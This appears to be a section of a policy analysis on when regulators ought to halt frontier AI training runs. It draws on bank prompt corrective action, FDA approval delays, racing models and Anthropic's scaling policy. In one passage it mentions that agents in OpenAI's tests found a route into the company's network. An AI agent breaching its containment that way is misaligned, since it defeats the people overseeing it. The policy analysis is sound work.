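Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, a system that requires regulators to act when a bank's capital (roughly what it owns minus what it owes) falls below set levels. The thresholds below were in force in 2011. The first two ratios give more weight to riskier loans and investments. Core capital is mainly shareholders' money.

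| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 6% | At least 5% |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | At least 4% |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

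A bank that misses any one of the three ratios falls below the top two categories. An undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, and regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. Regulators can move a bank to a lower category for unsafe practices, so they have more freedom to be strict than to be lenient.

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was the system's first serious test. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed the 569 banks that fell below the thresholds between early 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each causing a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. As a share of assets, losses from the 270 failures were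 similar to those from the 25 banks that failed without first triggering the rules.

The rules may still have helped. Some banks may have raised capital early to stay above the thresholds, and they would not appear among the 569. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But the triggers came too late for many banks. Nearly half of those that failed had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters before they did. Capital falls only after loans go bad, but poor management and risky lending are visible earlier.

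Regulators often noticed those earlier signs but did not act on them. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. The same thing happened before Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that regulators had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 but had taken no enforcement action. Both banks still had strong capital measures in 2022, so the automatic triggers did not help. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed.

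GAO has argued since 1991 for triggers tied to specific unsafe practices, but Congress had not adopted any by February 2026. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider stronger action when a bank leaves a problem uncorrected. Under that guidance, examiners would have had to consider stronger action against Signature Bank as early as 2019, but they could still have decided to wait.

A trigger based on incidents in a training run has the same weakness as one based on capital, because incidents happen after something has gone wrong. A trigger based on conduct could work sooner. For example, a rule could require the regulator to pause a run if the developer leaves a serious alert unanswered, runs agents without the required monitoring, or fails to repair a known weakness by a set date. In the Hugging Face case, such a rule might have stopped OpenAI's tests in late June, when staff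 already knew that agents had found a route into the company's network.

### Why drug regulators may be too strict

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has described the opposite pressure, to wait for more evidence before approving a drug, in his work on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Journalists and members of Congress can identify the victims of a dangerous drug and trace the harm to the agency's decision to approve it. When the agency delays a good drug, people die of a disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. Withdrawing a drug can also damage the FDA's reputation for protecting the public, because it means admitting that the agency approved the drug too soon.

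This pressure would raise the stopping threshold in the training example. An official who counts all the harm from incompetent developers but only half the benefits lost by stopping competent ones would set the threshold at 0.75 instead of 0.6. That official would not let a developer with a reputation of 0.7 start, even though its first stage would be worth 0.5 to society on average.

The FDA's caution partly depends on who would complain about a delay, because organised patients can make delay more visible. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs faster when the disease received more news coverage and its patients had a wealthier organisation representing them.

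A regulator's mistakes also depend on what companies choose to submit. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does, decides how long to test it, and then chooses whether to apply for approval. Some firms can afford testing more easily than others, so the regulator may make different kinds of mistakes with large and small firms even if it treats them alike.

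A hypothetical example shows why this makes a regulator's record hard to interpret. Suppose an application costs a developer 3, permission is worth 10, and 90% of competent developers and 20% of incompetent ones would pass the regulator's test. Incompetent developers do not apply, because their expected gain of 2 is less than the cost of 3. All the applicants are therefore competent, and every refusal is a mistake. The test is deterring every incompetent developer, although critics could fairly say that the regulator has never refused one. If the regulator responded by making the test easier, so that 40% of incompetent developers would pass, their expected gain would rise to 4 and they would start applying.

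### Both pressures in the same run

Before a run starts, the regulator has no earlier decision to defend and risks blame mainly for letting an incompetent developer begin. Once it has given permission, halting the run may look like admitting a mistake. The same official might therefore refuse to let one developer start when the probability that it is competent is 0.7, yet let another continue when that probability is only 0.37.

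This problem would be smaller under a law like the FRONTIER Act, because developers would not need the government's approval to begin training. California's plan could make it worse, because stopping a developer that had passed a verifier's checks could raise questions about the verifier and the state's decision to license it.

A regulator may be blamed more for needlessly halting a training run than for needlessly delaying a drug, because AI companies have money, lawyers and investors who can publicise their losses. The harm from being too lenient is also less visible than in medicine if developers can keep contained incidents private. It is therefore unclear whether the regulator would tend to stop runs too soon or wait too long. A well-publicised incident would probably make officials stricter, while a long period without one would make them more reluctant to interrupt expensive runs.

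Technical expertise should make a regulator less inclined to wait, because a regulator known for good audits can present a halt as a success, as in Morrison and White's model. It should also make the regulator less inclined to stop runs too soon, because the regulator can examine developers after halting them and find out whether it was wrong. Published criteria could also help by giving officials some protection from blame when they follow the rules, but developers can then concentrate on staying just within those rules.

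A separate body could decide whether to halt a run that the first regulator had approved. Morrison and White suggest a similar division for banks. In the United States, the FDIC closes banks that other agencies often supervise, so it has less reason to protect those agencies' reputations. But dividing responsibility slows action. Britain split responsibility among three institutions, and critics blamed that arrangement for the slow response to Northern Rock.

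If the separate body reviews only halts, officials can avoid scrutiny by letting runs continue, which would make them more lenient. The FRONTIER Act's provisions for court review have this weakness, since they apply only to orders, not to decisions against issuing one. Investigating only after a disaster would make officials stricter. The body should therefore review a sample of both halts and permissions, including cases where nothing visibly went wrong.

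### Should a halt be automatic?

An automatic trigger takes the decision away from a reluctant regulator, but it doesn't use what the regulator knows about the developer. Suppose there are equal numbers of developers with reputations of 0.9 and 0.7, and the competent ones take care. After an incident in the first stage, a developer that started at 0.9 falls to 0.69 and should continue, while one that started at 0.7 falls to 0.37 and should stop. A rule that halts every run after an incident loses 0.06 for each developer in the 0.9 group. A regulator that never halts anyone loses 0.22 for each developer in the 0.7 group. The automatic rule is therefore better if the regulator would otherwise fail to halt more than about 27% of the developers that should stop.

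The argument for an automatic rule is stronger when the possible harm is greater. If an incompetent developer's stage loses 98, the regulator should forgive an incident only if the developer's reputation was above about 0.995 beforehand. Few developers could have earned such a reputation, so a rule that ignores reputation would rarely change the decision. An automatic halt would also give the most trusted developers a reason to take care, because the regulator could no longer forgive them.

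However, companies and their customers will react to any known trigger. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2017) shows that if a regulator steps in after fewer withdrawals, depositors may rush to withdraw their money before it does, which can make the bank less stable. A developer that expected a halt might similarly hurry through its riskiest work and hide its incidents.

An automatic pause followed by an audit avoids the worst of these problems. The regulator would have to investigate, but could use the audit and the developer's record to decide what happens next. But a pause does less to encourage care. With the earlier figures, a competent developer that reports an incident loses about 2 from the pause and the risk of failing the audit. Care lowers its chance of an incident by 15 percentage points, which saves it 0.3 on average, less than the 1 it gives up by taking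 care. The regulator would therefore need to combine the pause with another incentive, such as a deposit that the developer forfeits if it fails the audit.

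## What changes when rivals keep training

In the example so far, a stage the regulator halts usually doesn't happen. But frontier developers compete, so if a regulator halts one, a rival may take on its customers and engineers and run a stage it would not otherwise have run. The value of the halt then depends on how competent the rival is.

### Who runs the stage instead

Suppose that after a halt there is a 50% chance that a rival with a reputation of 0.4 carries out the same stage. The rival's stage is worth 5 × 0.4 − 3 = −1, so halting is worth −0.5 instead of 0. The regulator should now allow any stage worth more than −0.5, which lowers the threshold without learning from 0.6 to 0.5. If the rival might take over either of two stages in this way, the threshold with learning falls from 0.558 to 0.457.

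A more competent rival has the opposite effect. If the rival's reputation is 0.8, its stage is worth +1, so halting is worth +0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.7. The regulator should then stop a developer with a reputation of 0.65, even though that developer's stage would benefit society, because a better developer may take its place.

In general, the threshold without learning is

0.6 + d(q − 0.6),

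where *q* is the rival's reputation and *d* is how much the halt raises the chance that the rival runs the stage. If the rival would have run its own stage anyway, *d* is zero and the threshold stays at 0.6, however reckless the rival is. A developer that opposes a halt by pointing to a worse rival therefore has to show that the halt would make the rival do more.

Rivals that keep training affect the threshold most when the possible harm is large. Suppose a stage run by an incompetent developer loses 98. A rival with a 0.4 chance of being competent and a *d* of 0.5 then lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.69, where the stage loses 29 on average. With a *d* of 0.1, the threshold is 0.92, but nobody can measure *d* well.

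A bad rival also weakens the threat of a halt. With the threshold at 0.5, the range of reputations in which a competent developer benefits from taking care moves from 0.5–0.857 to 0.4–0.8. A competent developer at 0.82 would no longer take care, because the regulator would let its run continue after an incident to keep the rival out.

If the regulator can halt the rival too, it should do so at a reputation of 0.4, and the first developer's threshold returns to 0.6. The problem therefore arises mainly with rivals the regulator cannot halt, such as foreign ones.

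ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that foreign rivals would gain less from an American slowdown than many people assume. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following them, such as training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American companies have already proved. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would use up part of their lead but probably not all of it.

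These rough estimates concern a slowdown by all American developers. If a regulator halted only one, Chinese developers could still follow the others. But drafting could make *d* negative. Suppose a rival at 0.4 would run the stage with probability 0.6 if the leader continued, and with probability 0.4 if the regulator halted the leader. The threshold then rises to 0.64.

### Two firms and one disaster

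*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. Both firms know how large the risk is.

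A firm wants to keep training as long as this raises its profit at a faster rate than disaster threatens to wipe that profit out. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never developed anything, and no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival froze at the same level. A firm can safely stop at this upper limit because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

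In one of the paper's numerical examples, if a unit of time is a year, better technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30% a year. While the firms are level, taking customers from the rival adds another 50%. The rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. The firms cannot both stop before about 1.9 years, and they may continue until 3.5 years, when the disaster rate reaches 80%. Yet both would earn more on average if they could commit to stopping together after one year.

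Fudenberg and Koh's firms decide for themselves when to stop. Their formulas also show what a regulator could change in this example:

| Regulator's power | How far the leading firm goes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None, and both firms go to the upper limit | 3.5 years | 78% |
| It stops one firm after one year | 2.3 years | 54% |
| It stops both firms after one year | 1 year | 22% |

Stopping one firm helps because the other then gains less from extending its lead over a rival that is no longer training. This contradicts the common claim that halting one developer achieves nothing. But the model does not include incompetent firms. If the regulator stopped the more competent developer, the risk from the one that continued could be higher than in the table.

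The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If the danger continued at the level already reached, a firm would stop only if the danger was growing fast enough. It never grows that fast in this example, so the upper limit would disappear. Firms in the model also cannot restart after stopping, though they can after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting might either prolong the race or help firms stop earlier.

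### Slow news and distrust

Both firms may race forever if news of a stop travels slowly, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival followed. In another of the paper's examples, where racing leads to disaster after one year on average, this happens only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, so slow news alone does little to prevent a stop.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has only a 1 in 12 chance of being rational and will otherwise never stop. If both firms are in fact rational and plan to stop today, either could instead keep training until it learns that the other has stopped.

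With an average delay of three years, stopping today spares a firm an average loss of 0.45 of a year's profit, more than the 0.40 it can expect to lose by stopping if its rival never does. Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. With a delay of one year, stopping today saves only 0.26, so each firm prefers to wait for the other and neither ever stops. With a delay of three months, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival would soon follow. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most 55%.

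As detection gets faster, stopping can therefore become less likely at first, then more likely once detection is fast enough. A regulator with power over both firms could avoid this by stopping them at the same time. If it had power over only one, it could announce a halt immediately but could not assure that firm that its rival would stop too.

### Rivals as a yardstick

Rivals can also help a regulator judge competence. An incident may mean that a developer is incompetent or that its tests were hard, and another developer's record on the same tests helps the regulator tell which. Economists call this *relative performance evaluation*. In 1985 Andrei Shleifer proposed a version called *yardstick competition* for regulated monopolies, in which the price a firm may charge depends on the costs of similar firms instead of its own.

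Suppose a set of tests is equally likely to be ordinary or very hard. On ordinary tests, 10% of competent developers and 40% of incompetent ones have an incident, compared with 60% and 80% on very hard tests. A developer with a reputation of 0.7 has an incident, which lowers its reputation to 0.58, so the regulator should stop the developer's last stage. But if a rival that the regulator knows to be competent also had an incident on these tests, they were probably very hard. The developer's reputation is then 0.62, and the regulator should let it continue. If the rival had no incident, the developer's reputation is 0.53.

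OpenAI made this kind of argument when it replied to California's lawsuit that every major lab has the same problem. The regulator could check that claim only if the labs had run comparable tests with comparable monitoring. If a rival's tests were easier, its clean record would unfairly count against the developer.

A government tester can set every developer the same tasks only if they all take part. An article on the legal news site Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, a first for a major model. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has called on other developers to publish their models' perplexity. That would help compare the models' capabilities, but not how well the developers contain them.

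Comparing developers also fails if they collude. If they all agreed to take no care, each one's incidents would make the tests look harder and so excuse the others' incidents. Such an agreement would be fairly easy to reach because there are only a few frontier developers. Even without collusion, comparison gives a developer less reason to warn its rivals about a flaw in their containment.

### Anthropic's policy and the calls to slow together

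In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out useful research on safety. The policy says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

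When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It said that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

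This resembles the displacement calculation, except that the developer estimates its rivals' competence and *d* for itself. If every developer accepts the argument, none of them will stop. Suppose two developers each have a reputation of 0.55, but each believes that the other's is 0.4 and that *d* is 0.5. Each calculates a threshold of 0.5 and continues. Society loses 0.25 on each stage, although it would lose nothing if both stopped.

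Commitments that depend on rivals have a similar weakness. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. techtrenches.dev dismissed this as a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will never slow down. As a prediction of Anthropic's behaviour, that goes too far, since the company later delayed its next model on its own. But a regulator could not count on such a pledge when it most needed to.

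A leading developer may also be partly responsible for the race it cites as a reason to continue. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leader can also pull others towards safer practices. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and that by Amodei's own account Anthropic could influence other developers' safety practices from second place.

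If no developer will stop alone, they could instead slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. In September, Amodei called for such a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him.

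Amodei's November proposals would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait 14 days, with exemptions for safety work, according to techtrenches.dev. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. A common rule would bring *d* close to zero among the companies it covered, but foreign developers could keep training. The development deadlines in Gan's model reflect that fear.

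By early December Congress had passed no such law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, reports that David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objects that large companies can absorb the costs of Amodei's rules more easily than start-ups can. Limiting the rules to frontier runs would reduce this problem, because few small companies attempt such runs.

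Amodei had also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, Mondaq reports. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Talks could also help competitors agree on what to hide from a regulator that compares their records. If the government set the waiting period, the companies would not need to negotiate it with each other.
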